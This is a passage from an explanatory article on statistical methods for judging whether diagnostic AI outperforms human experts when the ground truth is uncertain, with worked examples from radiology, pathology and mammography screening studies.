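An overly lenient panel has the opposite effect. If the AI also flags 40 healthy people whom the expert clears, and the panel settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, the panel will wrongly confirm about 20 of those false alarms. The AI's sensitivity will then appear to be 98% and the expert's 77%, only because the AI flags more people.

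Laboratory researchers know this problem well from a simpler design, in which they compare a new test with an established one and recheck only the disagreements. Every disagreement initially counts as an error by the new test, so rechecking can lower its error count but can't raise it. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts generally advise against the method because it produces biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration warned about the practice in 2007, singling it out for "special attention" in the notice announcing its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

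Researchers can learn from the disagreements without changing the accuracy score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for microbes in joint fluid, ran further tests on samples that gave conflicting results. It reported the results of these tests but calculated the panel's accuracy from the original comparison. This works less well when the original standard is an expert's reading, because every case that only the AI found would still count as an AI error.

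### Two studies that used this design

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI with radiologists' routine reports on CT scans ordered to check 3,316 patients for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The AI and the report both found a clot in 633 patients and both found none in 2,588. Two reviewers examined only the other 95 scans, and a third settled any disagreement between them. The reviewers could see both the report and the AI's output.

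By this standard, the AI missed 23 clots and the radiologists missed 60, for sensitivities of 96.8% and 91.6%. The AI raised two false alarms and the radiologists raised nine. (These errors add up to 94, one fewer than the number of scans reviewed.)

The reviewers accepted 60 of the 62 clots that only the AI had reported, but just 23 of the 32 that only the radiologists had reported. The AI may have been more reliable, or the reviewers may have deferred to it. The AI's lead in sensitivity would disappear only if the reviewers had wrongly accepted at least 37 of those 60 clots. That is a lot, but 46 of the 60 were in the smallest branches of the lung's arteries, where radiologists often disagree and tend to report clots that aren't there. Among larger clots, the radiologists missed 14 and the AI missed seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

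The same AI did less well in an earlier study. One radiologist set the reference standard, with access to the report and the AI's output, and could ask a senior colleague for help. The AI's specificity was 95.8%, compared with 99.1% for the radiologists, and its slightly higher sensitivity could have been due to chance. The patients and scanners also differed between the studies, so the choice of reviewers may not explain the difference in results.

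*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for 848 stomach biopsies in Wales. Pathologists first made their diagnoses without the AI. The researchers accepted the diagnoses that the AI agreed with, and at least two pathologists discussed the rest, knowing what the AI had found. Several of the researchers worked for Ibex, which makes the AI.

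The review confirmed eight abnormalities that the original pathologists had missed. One was a cancer that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer. A chemical stain then revealed the cancer cells, so this finding didn't depend only on a second opinion. The other seven were patches of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. Those findings depended on the reviewers' judgment.

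The AI detected all 40 known cancers, but it may have missed others, because the study would have counted any cancer that both the AI and the pathologist missed as a benign biopsy. The evidence that the AI is better than pathologists is also thin. The pathologists had originally missed one of the 40 cancers. For intestinal metaplasia, the AI missed about five of 98 cases and the pathologists missed seven.

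Both studies could have sent the reviewers a random sample of the agreed cases, unlabeled and mixed in with the disagreements. In the lung study, a tenth of the scans that both the AI and the radiologists had cleared would have been about 259 scans. If the reviewers had found clots in three of them, this would suggest that the AI and the radiologists had both missed clots in about 30 scans in all. The AI's estimated sensitivity would then fall from 96.8% to about 93%, and the radiologists' from 91.6% to about 88%.

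## Estimating accuracy when the truth is never observed

Researchers sometimes have only several imperfect answers for each patient, such as an AI's output, two radiologists' readings and a blood test, with no biopsy, follow-up or panel that knows more than the experts under test. Statisticians can still estimate how accurate each of these is without learning which patients were sick, but they have to make an assumption, usually that the tests' errors are independent of one another. This is doubtful when experts with similar training read the same scans, or when an AI has learned from their labels.

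### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the reference standard is wrong, they can calculate the true results from the apparent ones. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, experts with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labelled 270 as having cancer, including 180 of the 200 whom the AI flagged.

In any group, these experts should label 90% of the people with cancer and 5% of the people without it. If x people in the whole study have cancer, then:

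0.90x + 0.05(2,000 − x) = 270, so x = 200

The same equation gives the number of real cancers, y, among the 200 people the AI flagged:

0.90y + 0.05(200 − y) = 180, so y = 200

The AI therefore found all 200 cancers and raised no false alarms, which is correct, because the AI in that example was perfect.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that this correction, which it credits to Staquet and colleagues, works well when the two tests err independently. It also reanalyzed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in the anus. The cell test had a sensitivity of 65% when judged against small punch biopsies. An earlier study had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%, and correcting for those errors raised the estimate of the cell test's sensitivity to 89%.

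A second correction, credited to Brenner, lowered the same figure to 50%. Sherwin believes the comparison rests on a misreading of Brenner's formulas, which calculate apparent accuracy from true accuracy. Using them to correct apparent accuracy would apply the distortion a second time.

Even the right formula needs precise error rates. If researchers in the cancer example believed that the experts' specificity was 97% instead of 95%, they would calculate that 241 people had cancer and that the perfect AI had a sensitivity of 83%. If they believed it was 93%, they would get an impossible sensitivity of 128%. The problem is worse for rare diseases. In simulations where only 1% or 2% of people were sick, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions, because the formula divided by numbers close to zero. The prevalence of cancer in breast screening is also in this 1% to 2% range.

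Shared errors are more dangerous because they can produce a believable wrong answer. Suppose another AI has learned some of the experts' mistakes. It finds 160 of the 200 cancers, including only six of the 20 that the experts missed. It also raises 90 false alarms, 25 of them on people whom the experts had mislabelled as having cancer. Its true sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%. Of the 250 people it flags, the experts had labelled 179 as having cancer, and from these counts the correction gives an estimated sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 97%.

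In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one of them shared the reference's errors and the other did not. This happened in the earlier example where a second expert outscored a perfect AI by sharing the labelling experts' mistakes.

The error rates also need a source, normally a study in which similar patients had a more definitive test. Researchers who can run such a study can often test the AI in it directly.

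### Combining several tests by a fixed rule

When no single test is good enough, researchers may combine several into a composite reference standard. They set a rule in advance, such as counting a patient as having the disease if any test is positive. The rule is easy to repeat because it doesn't depend on a panel's judgment.

Adding more tests can make such a standard worse. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, each available test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and each test's errors are unrelated to the others'. The table shows what happens if one positive result is enough to classify a patient as having the disease.

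| Tests combined | Composite's sensitivity | Composite's specificity | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 52% |
| 3 | 99% | 86% | 44% |

Each new test finds a few more sick patients but also adds false positives among the healthy, who outnumber the sick nine to one. With three tests, most of the patients who count as diseased are actually healthy, and the AI is marked wrong for calling them healthy. Requiring two positive results out of three would work much better here, and the perfect AI would then appear 93% sensitive.

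*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* warns of this effect and adds that the results vary with prevalence, so they may not be comparable across studies. In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) showed that the any-positive rule is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if every test in the composite has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of those of the test under evaluation. They found that tests for chlamydia don't meet these conditions.

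Some laboratory tests have nearly perfect specificity. *Sensitivity of ID NOW and RT–PCR for detection of SARS-CoV-2* compared two kinds of COVID-19 test by assuming that neither gives false positives and counting any positive result as a real infection. This is a reasonable way to compare their sensitivity, but it can't reveal a false positive from either test. Radiologists do raise false alarms, so counting a case as diseased whenever any of them reads it as positive would give a poor reference standard.

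Researchers comparing an AI with experts should leave both out of the composite, which can be difficult if one of them already influences the diagnosis. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) examines this problem in studies of a protein that doctors use to diagnose Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The composite standard for living patients includes the protein, and the only alternative that doesn't is an autopsy, which few patients have. The same problem will arise with diagnostic AI in hospitals where doctors already consult it, because its output will have influenced the diagnoses in patients' records.

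### How latent class models work

A latent class model estimates the accuracy of all the tests together and doesn't treat any of them as the reference. It assumes that every patient belongs to one of two hidden ("latent") classes, sick or healthy, and calculates how often each combination of test results should occur. If p is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, and the AI and the expert err independently, then:

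Share of patients whom both flag = p·Se(AI)·Se(expert) + (1−p)(1−Sp(AI))(1−Sp(expert))

Similar equations cover patients whom only one of them flags and patients whom neither flags. A computer then searches for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce the observed frequencies.

This can work only if the data contain enough information. Two tests give four combinations of results, but their shares must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that adding a second group of patients solves this problem. Two groups give six independent shares, and there are six unknowns because the second group adds only its own prevalence.

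*Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of tests for a tapeworm, sets out the assumptions: the two groups must have different prevalences, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must err independently. Equal accuracy is doubtful if one group comes from screening and the other from a hospital, where tumours tend to be larger and easier to see. With three tests, one group is enough, because there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

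With three tests it is also possible to see how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let C be the share of patients whom two tests both flag, minus the share expected if their results were unrelated. If the tests err independently, C equals p(1−p) multiplied by the Youden's index of each test. For an AI and two experts, A and B, the prevalence and A's accuracy then cancel out:

C(AI, A) / C(B, A) = Youden's index of the AI / Youden's index of B

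So if the AI agrees with A more closely than B does, the AI is more accurate than B on this measure. Likewise, if the AI agrees with B more closely than A does, it is more accurate than A. Researchers could therefore find, without knowing which patients were sick, that the AI is more accurate than both experts.

### When experts share mistakes

If A and B trained together and tend to miss the same tumours, the calculation overstates how accurate each of them is relative to the AI, because their shared mistakes make them agree more.

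In an extreme case, two experts always give the same answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have cancer. The experts find 160 of the cancers and raise 40 false alarms. The AI finds 180 and also raises 40 false alarms, and its errors are independent of theirs.

| | AI flags | AI clears |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts flag | 146 | 54 |
| Both experts clear | 74 | 726 |

A model that assumes independent errors can fit the experts' perfect agreement only if the experts never make a mistake, so it estimates their sensitivity and specificity at 100%. It estimates the AI's sensitivity at 73% (146 out of 200) and its specificity at 91% (726 out of 800), although the true figures are 90% and 95%. The model counts the 36 cancers that only the AI found as false alarms, just as if the experts had supplied the labels. It also reproduces every number in the table exactly, so the researchers could not detect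 the error from the data.

Real experts don't agree on everything, but the same bias appears when their errors overlap only partly. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated studies of melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Each study had five tests and 500 patients, half of them infected. Four of the tests were blood tests that could make the same mistakes, and the fifth was a culture, whose errors were independent of theirs.

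When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, a model that assumed independence underestimated the culture's specificity. Its 95% credible interval, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time, did so in only 8.3% of 1,000 simulated studies. This was probably because an infected patient whom only the culture detected looked like a healthy patient with a false-positive culture. When the model allowed for shared errors among infected patients, the interval contained the true specificity in 96.9% of studies. An AI tested alongside four similarly trained radiologists would be in the same position as the culture, because the radiologists may miss the same cases.

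Keddie and colleagues still found that assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. But the advantage shrinks as the experts' errors overlap more, and it disappears in the extreme case above.

### Why shared errors are hard to detect

Researchers usually check a latent class model by comparing its predictions with the data. If two tests agree more often than the model predicts, they may share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) evaluates such checks on 504,000 simulated studies. Each study had four tests, and the first two shared errors among sick patients.

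The most sensitive check flagged the correct pair, the first and second tests, in only 12.1% of the simulated studies. In 64.9%, it flagged the third and fourth tests, whose errors were independent, so a researcher who relied on it would have added a correction for the wrong pair. This happens because the model can fit the first pair's high agreement by overestimating their accuracy, and the resulting estimates no longer fit the other pair. In one setting, the first two tests agreed on 87% of patients and the model predicted 86%. The other two agreed on 82%, but the model predicted 79%.

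The check detected a problem with the model in 74.3% of the studies overall, but in only 58.5% of those with 500 patients. The estimated sensitivities of the first two tests were too high by a median of 9.4 percentage points. The checks worked as intended mainly when the two independent tests were much more accurate than the pair that shared errors. A small advantage for AI over experts would be harder to recognise.

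*Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) also found that studies of the usual size are too small for these checks to detect important violations. Many studies don't report any checks. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed independent errors. At least a quarter gave readers no information for checking the model.

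Researchers can add terms for shared errors to the model, but the number of tests limits how many they can estimate. Four tests give 15 independent frequencies, and the basic model uses nine of them to estimate the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. That leaves enough for at most six more terms. But four tests form six pairs, and each pair can share errors among sick patients and among healthy patients, which makes 12 possible terms. Researchers therefore have to choose which terms to include or bring in information from outside the study.

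Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about shared errors can all fit the data well and still give different accuracy estimates. When Keddie and colleagues reanalyzed real data from 320 patients in Thailand, the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74% depending on the model.

*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested a more flexible kind of model. It gave promising but variable results when the researchers specified which tests shared errors. They also tried including a term for every pair of tests and automatically shrinking the unimportant terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only among the sick or only among the healthy, but with more complicated patterns the calculations often failed to converge on an answer.

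Choosing tests that are unlikely to share errors is safer. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* gives the example of looking for a tumour by physical examination, imaging and microscopy. In a comparison with AI, a blood test would therefore add more information than another radiologist reading the same scan. If several radiologists take part, the model should allow for shared errors among them from the start.

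### Bounds from agreement

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, offer a simpler approach. They calculate an upper bound on the average human annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the AI's, rather than estimating everyone's accuracy. If the AI's lower bound is above the human upper bound, and two assumptions hold, the AI is more accurate than the average annotator.

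The ceiling follows from the fact that two annotators who both give the right answer must agree. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right. Assume also that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual, which makes sense because some cases are easy for everyone. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then:

Agreement between them ≥ share of cases both get right ≥ a₁ × a₂

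Now take every possible pair of annotators, including each annotator paired with herself, for whom agreement is 100%. The average of all the products of two accuracies is the square of the average accuracy. So:

Average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

Suppose three annotators label 10,000 cases, and any two of them agree on 80% of the cases. There are nine ordered pairs, three of which match an annotator with themselves and so agree 100% of the time. The average agreement is (3 × 100% + 6 × 80%) / 9 = 86.7%. The square root of that, 93.1%, is an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy.

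This ceiling remains valid when annotators make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes increase agreement, which raises the ceiling and makes it harder for the AI to exceed. If the annotators always agreed, the ceiling would be 100% and no AI could be shown to be better.

The share of cases on which the AI matches the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote, is a lower bound on the AI's accuracy if, when that label is wrong, the AI gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. The matching rate includes cases where the AI repeats a mistake, but it leaves out cases where the AI is right and the label is wrong. Under this assumption, there are at least as many cases of the second kind as of the first, so the AI's accuracy is at least as high as its matching rate.

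An AI that matches the majority on 95% of cases would therefore be at least 95% accurate and would beat the 93.1% ceiling. Both percentages come from a sample, so Xu and colleagues also calculate how confident researchers can be in the result. Their simpler method works as follows:

- The gap between floor and ceiling is 0.95 − 0.93095 = 0.01905.
- Half the gap, 0.00953, is an allowance for error in the average agreement. Adding it raises the ceiling to √(0.86667 + 0.00953) = 0.93605.
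- That leaves 0.95 − 0.93605 = 0.01395 as an allowance for error in the AI's rate of matching.
- The chance that sampling error exceeds the first allowance is at most exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.00953²) = 0.163. For the second, it is at most exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.01395²) = 0.020.
- The confidence is 1 − 0.163 − 0.020 = 0.817, or about 82%.

Their other method searches for the best way to divide the gap, which raises the confidence to about 91%. With only 1,000 cases and the same percentages, both methods would give a number below zero, so they would guarantee nothing. These figures account for sampling error but not for the chance that an assumption is wrong.

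### What the bounds showed on language tasks

Xu and colleagues applied their method to published results on two collections of text. In one, annotators rated sentences from film reviews by how positive or negative they were. In the other, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

Self-pairs make the ceiling higher than necessary when there are few annotators, so the researchers also calculated a ceiling without them. The table compares both ceilings with the best model listed for each task.

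| Task | Ceiling with self-pairs | Ceiling without self-pairs | Best model matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two categories | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Film reviews, five categories | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentence pairs, three categories | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best models scored above both ceilings on two of the three tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that several models were already better than the average human annotator. Using the lower ceiling, they report at least 99.97% confidence for the best model on sentence pairs. For the best model on two-category film reviews, confidence was only 47% or 62%, depending on how they divided the gap, because that test had 1,821 cases instead of 10,000.

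But the lower ceiling is unproven, and it can be wrong when annotators differ in skill. If one annotator is always right and another is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, they agree on half the cases. The ceiling without self-pairs would then be √0.5, or 70.7%, but their average accuracy is 75%. With the proven ceiling, the same formulas give a confidence of only about 58% to 71% for the sentence-pair model and no guarantee for the film-review model. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the paper's confidence scores suggest.

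### When the AI repeats the label's mistakes

The assumption behind the floor can easily fail for an AI that has learned the experts' consistent mistakes. With two categories, an AI that doesn't repeat the label's mistake must be right, so the assumption requires it to be right on at least half of the cases that the label got wrong. Xu and colleagues call their assumptions mild and point out that even random guessing satisfies this one, but a random guesser hasn't learned the experts' mistakes.

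In the example with three annotators, suppose the majority label is wrong on 1,110 of the 10,000 cases and the average annotator is right on 84.9%. Both are possible when each pair of annotators agrees on 80% of cases. Suppose also that the AI repeats all 1,110 mistakes and makes 500 of its own. It still matches the majority on 95% of cases, so the method would give 82% confidence that the AI beats the average annotator, but the AI is right on only 83.9% of cases.

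The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as the AI matches the label more closely. An AI that matches the label on 95% of cases can correct it on at most 5%. With two categories, the AI can be right on half of the label's mistakes only if the label is wrong on no more than 10% of all cases. For the film-review model that matched the label on 97.1% of cases, this limit on the label's error rate is 5.8%. To check the assumption, researchers therefore need to know roughly how often the label is wrong, which they can't observe.

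Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two simple tasks with known answers. Annotators looked at 100 pictures per task and named the most common colour or shape in each. Both assumptions held. The annotators' combined label was wrong on 19 of the shape pictures. The weaker of two AIs got 11 of these right (57.9%) and the stronger got 17 right (89.5%), but this is a tiny sample. The AIs had learned from computer-generated pictures, not from the annotators' answers, so they could not have picked up the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues did not test the harder case, an AI trained on expert labels.

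Such an AI might still pass if most of the errors in the label are random. Xu and colleagues cite research from 1970 in which a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions outperformed the experts.

Even if both assumptions hold, the result concerns only the average annotator, and the best one may be far more accurate. In the example above, the majority vote was right on 88.9% of cases, four percentage points more than the average annotator. The method can never show that an AI beats the majority vote, because the vote matches itself on every case. The annotators in the language tasks were also ordinary people recruited online, so beating their average is weak evidence that an AI would beat specialists.

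Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of cases with definitive answers. If the label is wrong on 8% of cases, a random sample of 500 would contain about 40 of its mistakes, enough to show whether the AI usually repeats them. Researchers could also use the same 500 cases to compare the AI with the experts directly. If the AI's advantage is too small to show up clearly in that sample, they can use the bounds to add evidence from thousands of unverified cases.

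## Designing the comparison between AI and experts

Even with a sound reference standard, two studies of the same AI can reach opposite conclusions about whether it outperforms experts. The result can depend on which experts the researchers choose, what information the experts and the AI receive, how many of the cases have the disease, and what threshold the AI uses to flag a case.

### Choosing the opponent

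European programmes usually have two people read each mammogram before arbitration, so an AI can match one reader and still perform worse than the whole process. In the Danish study of Transpara by Elhakim and colleagues, the AI and the first reader each found 1,301 of 2,041 cancers (63.7%) at the matched threshold. The two readers' combined decisions identified 1,509 (73.9%), though verification bias explains some of that difference.

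Arbitration also removes false alarms. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* covers 401,682 women whose mammograms two readers had interpreted independently. Among women attending for the first time, the first readers wanted to recall 9.57% and the second readers 8.86%, but the final recall rate was 7.52%. An AI that recalled 8% of these women would recall fewer than either reader but more than the programme did.

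What the AI should be compared with depends on the job it is meant to do. If it will replace the whole process, it has to outperform the final decision that process produces. If it will replace one of two readers, comparing it with a single reader is a reasonable start. Kelly and colleagues, who tested a Google AI on British mammograms, chose the first reader in advance as the fairest one to represent a typical reader. At four of their five screening services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the second reading wasn't independent.

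Beating a typical reader is much easier than beating the best one. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI from Lunit, which funded the study, with 1,258 British mammogram readers on ten test sets of 60 women each. The AI's AUC was 0.942, and the readers' average was 0.878. But the AI failed to locate 13 of the 328 tumours, and more than a third of the readers typically found each of those 13.

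To show that an AI beats the best experts, researchers would have to identify the top readers on one set of cases and test them on another, because the highest scorer among hundreds of people on a 60-case test owes part of that score to luck.

### What each side sees

Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the readers could do this but the AI saw only the current images, so the results show how the AI compares with readers at work. Taib and colleagues withheld earlier images from both sides. This is a fairer test of which side reads a single set of images better, but a win for the AI is weaker evidence that it would outperform readers in practice, where they would have the earlier images.

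Seeing earlier images can give readers a large advantage. In the arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, readers deciding on cases flagged by the process with the AI said that earlier images, where available, had changed their decision 60% of the time. This advantage may also explain why the AI in Kelly and colleagues' study did best relative to the readers at women's first visits.

Researchers should also report how many cases the AI couldn't read. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, a study in Aberdeen, the AI's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the mammograms it received. Warren and colleagues had to leave out 8.7%, because of things like breast implants or extra images. People still have to read these mammograms, so a comparison that leaves them out overstates how much work an AI could take over.

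### Test sets with too many cancers

Because cancer is rare in screening, Kelly and colleagues needed about 25,000 women per service to include roughly 200 cancers. Few studies can ask radiologists to reread that many mammograms, so researchers often use an enriched test set, in which a quarter or half of the cases have the disease. Adding cancers of the same kind doesn't change an AI's sensitivity or specificity, but it can change how people read the images.

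*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how large the change can be. Radiologists read mammograms of 758 Swedish women without knowing that half of the women received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The table compares these readings with those other radiologists had made of the same mammograms during ordinary screening. A case counts as flagged if either of two readers flagged it.

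| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, ordinary screening | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists, enriched test set | 84% | 67% |
| AI | 69% | 96% |

The same AI answers were compared with two groups of radiologists. The AI found more cancers than the original radiologists did at the same specificity, but it missed far more cancers and raised far fewer false alarms than the study radiologists did.

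Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that many of the women had cancer and began to flag images more readily. Enriching the sample with cancers may not explain the whole shift, because these were different radiologists and they had no earlier images or medical histories. They also knew that their decisions would not cause any woman to be recalled unnecessarily.

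The readers in Taib and colleagues' study may have behaved the same way. Their average specificity was 79.2% on a set of difficult cases in which 27% of the breasts had cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first readers in Kelly and colleagues' study of ordinary screening. At the developer's threshold, the Lunit AI's specificity was 87.4%, eight points higher than that of Taib's readers. This lead is therefore weak evidence that the AI would raise fewer false alarms than readers do in ordinary screening.

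Weighting the cases, as McKinney and colleagues did in their American test set, restores the normal mix of patients in the statistics, but it can't correct for people reading differently in a study than they do in ordinary practice. Weighting worked there because the researchers used decisions that radiologists had already made in ordinary practice. When a study needs new readings, the same people can do them for both sides of the comparison. Warren and colleagues had readers arbitrate cases for the processes with and without AI, so any artificial behaviour should have affected both.

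### The price of finding more cancers

An AI gives each mammogram a score, and its threshold determines which scores count as positive. With a lower threshold, the AI finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The table shows the AI's performance at the threshold used in Kelly and colleagues' study, with false alarms calculated from the published specificities.

| Per 1,000 women | First reader | AI |
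|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cancers not flagged | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| False alarms | 47 | 56 |

The AI flagged about 1.8 more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra cancer. This compares well with the first reader's overall rate of about six false alarms per cancer. But these figures count flags before arbitration, and some of the AI's flags on women with cancer marked the wrong spot.

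The AI therefore had higher sensitivity than the first reader but lower specificity. On these figures, the AI is the better choice if missing a cancer is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would agree that it is, but that is a value judgment, and a programme short of staff for follow-up tests might decide differently.

A reader can raise sensitivity by recalling more women, so part of the AI's lead could come from a lower threshold rather than better reading. To check this, researchers can raise the AI's threshold until its specificity equals the first reader's 95.2%, then compare sensitivity. If the AI still finds more cancers, it has higher sensitivity at the same specificity, so nobody has to weigh extra cancers found against extra false alarms.

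Kelly and colleagues report that matching human specificity could reduce false alarms while keeping cancer detection "competitive", but they did this analysis after seeing the results and give no figure in the main text. A rough calculation from their other numbers suggests that discarding 16% of the AI's flags at random would reduce its false alarms to the first reader's level and lower its sensitivity from 0.541 to about 0.456, still above the first reader's 0.437. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. But raising the AI's threshold would remove the least suspicious flags first, so it should miss fewer cancers than random removal would.

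Other studies have made the matched comparison, with mixed results. When Elhakim and colleagues matched Transpara's specificity to the first reader's, the AI found 58.7% of cancers and the first reader 63.7%, although verification bias favoured the reader. When Taib and colleagues matched the Lunit AI's specificity to the average reader's, the AI's sensitivity was 92.1% against the reader's 87.5%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI's lead was clearer (90.9% against 83.2%) when both sides also had to locate the tumour. Taib and colleagues chose the matching threshold from the same cases they used for the comparison, which can slightly overstate an AI's performance. It is safer to choose the threshold beforehand, using other patients.

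Comparing AUCs avoids choosing a threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including some that no clinic would use. It can also put human readers at a disadvantage if their rating scale is coarser than the AI's. In Taib and colleagues' study, the readers graded suspicion from 1 to 5, while the AI used a scale from 0 to 100. The usual method joins the few points from a five-grade scale with straight lines, which tends to understate the readers' AUC.

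### Counting only the disagreements

When the AI and the experts read the same mammograms, only the cancers that one side found and the other missed help show which is more sensitive. Cancers that both found or both missed don't change the difference between their totals.

Kelly and colleagues compared the two original readers with a pair made up of the first reader and the AI, before arbitration. The pair with the AI found 231 cancers that the human pair missed, and the human pair found 40 that the pair with the AI missed. If the pairs were equally good, each of these 271 cancers would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin. A paired test known as McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

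z = (231 − 40) / √(231 + 40) = 11.6

Chance alone would produce a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so this result is strong evidence of a real difference. The test doesn't use the other 1,730 cancers in the study. Researchers can run the same test on false alarms, using healthy women whom only one side flagged.

An unpaired test wastes information when both readings cover the same cases. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the radiologists read the cases again six weeks later with help from the AI. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. A test that treated the two readings as if they came from different women would give a p-value of about 0.04 for this drop in sensitivity, while the paired test gives about 0.002.

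The coin-toss comparison assumes cases are independent, but one radiologist may read thousands of mammograms and make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues allowed for this with a version of the test that groups mammograms by reader.

### From "not worse" to "better"

Many studies first test for non-inferiority, which means that the AI is not worse than the experts by more than a margin fixed in advance. Kelly and colleagues set the margin at five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers subtract the reader's result from the AI's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies above −5 points, the AI is non-inferior. If it also lies above zero, the AI is superior. The researchers test for superiority only after the AI has passed the first test, so they don't need to correct for multiple testing.

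The Google AI was superior to the first reader on sensitivity, by 10.4 points. Its specificity was 0.9 points lower, which was close enough to count as non-inferior, but the two weren't equal. The AI recalled 6.5% of women and the first reader recalled 5.5%, and with almost 116,000 women in the study, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Warren and colleagues found that the process with the AI was non-inferior to the process with two human readers, but did not find it superior. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, so the AI could have slightly lowered sensitivity or somewhat raised it.

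The value of a non-inferiority result depends on its margin. Kelly and colleagues' study used a margin of five percentage points. A loss of that size in sensitivity would have meant about 0.9 more missed cancers per 1,000 women, and in specificity about 49 more false alarms per 1,000, on top of the first reader's 47. An AI could therefore have almost doubled the number of false alarms and still been judged non-inferior.

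Kelly and colleagues describe their margin as strict compared with those in earlier breast-screening studies. Warren and colleagues used the same margin and suggest that future studies consider separate margins for sensitivity and specificity. Screening studies include so many healthy women that they can test a much narrower margin for specificity. The Google AI would probably have passed a two-point margin but not a one-point margin.

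### Comparing what happens to patients

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the groups' outcomes without settling who was right about each disputed image. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's design.

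In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI system Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious spots. They made the final decision on every mammogram. The AI placed roughly the top 1% of mammograms in its highest-risk category, and the radiologists recalled only 39% of those women.

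MASAI tested radiologists reading with AI support, not AI alone. A trial of AI alone would need a group in which no radiologist could overrule the AI.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of hidden tumours, so if one way of reading misses more of them, more should be diagnosed in that group before the next screening. The women didn't know which group they were in, so their assignment couldn't affect how soon they went to a doctor with a lump.

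*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the number of interval cancers, from *AI support in breast cancer screening* (Lund University).

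| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
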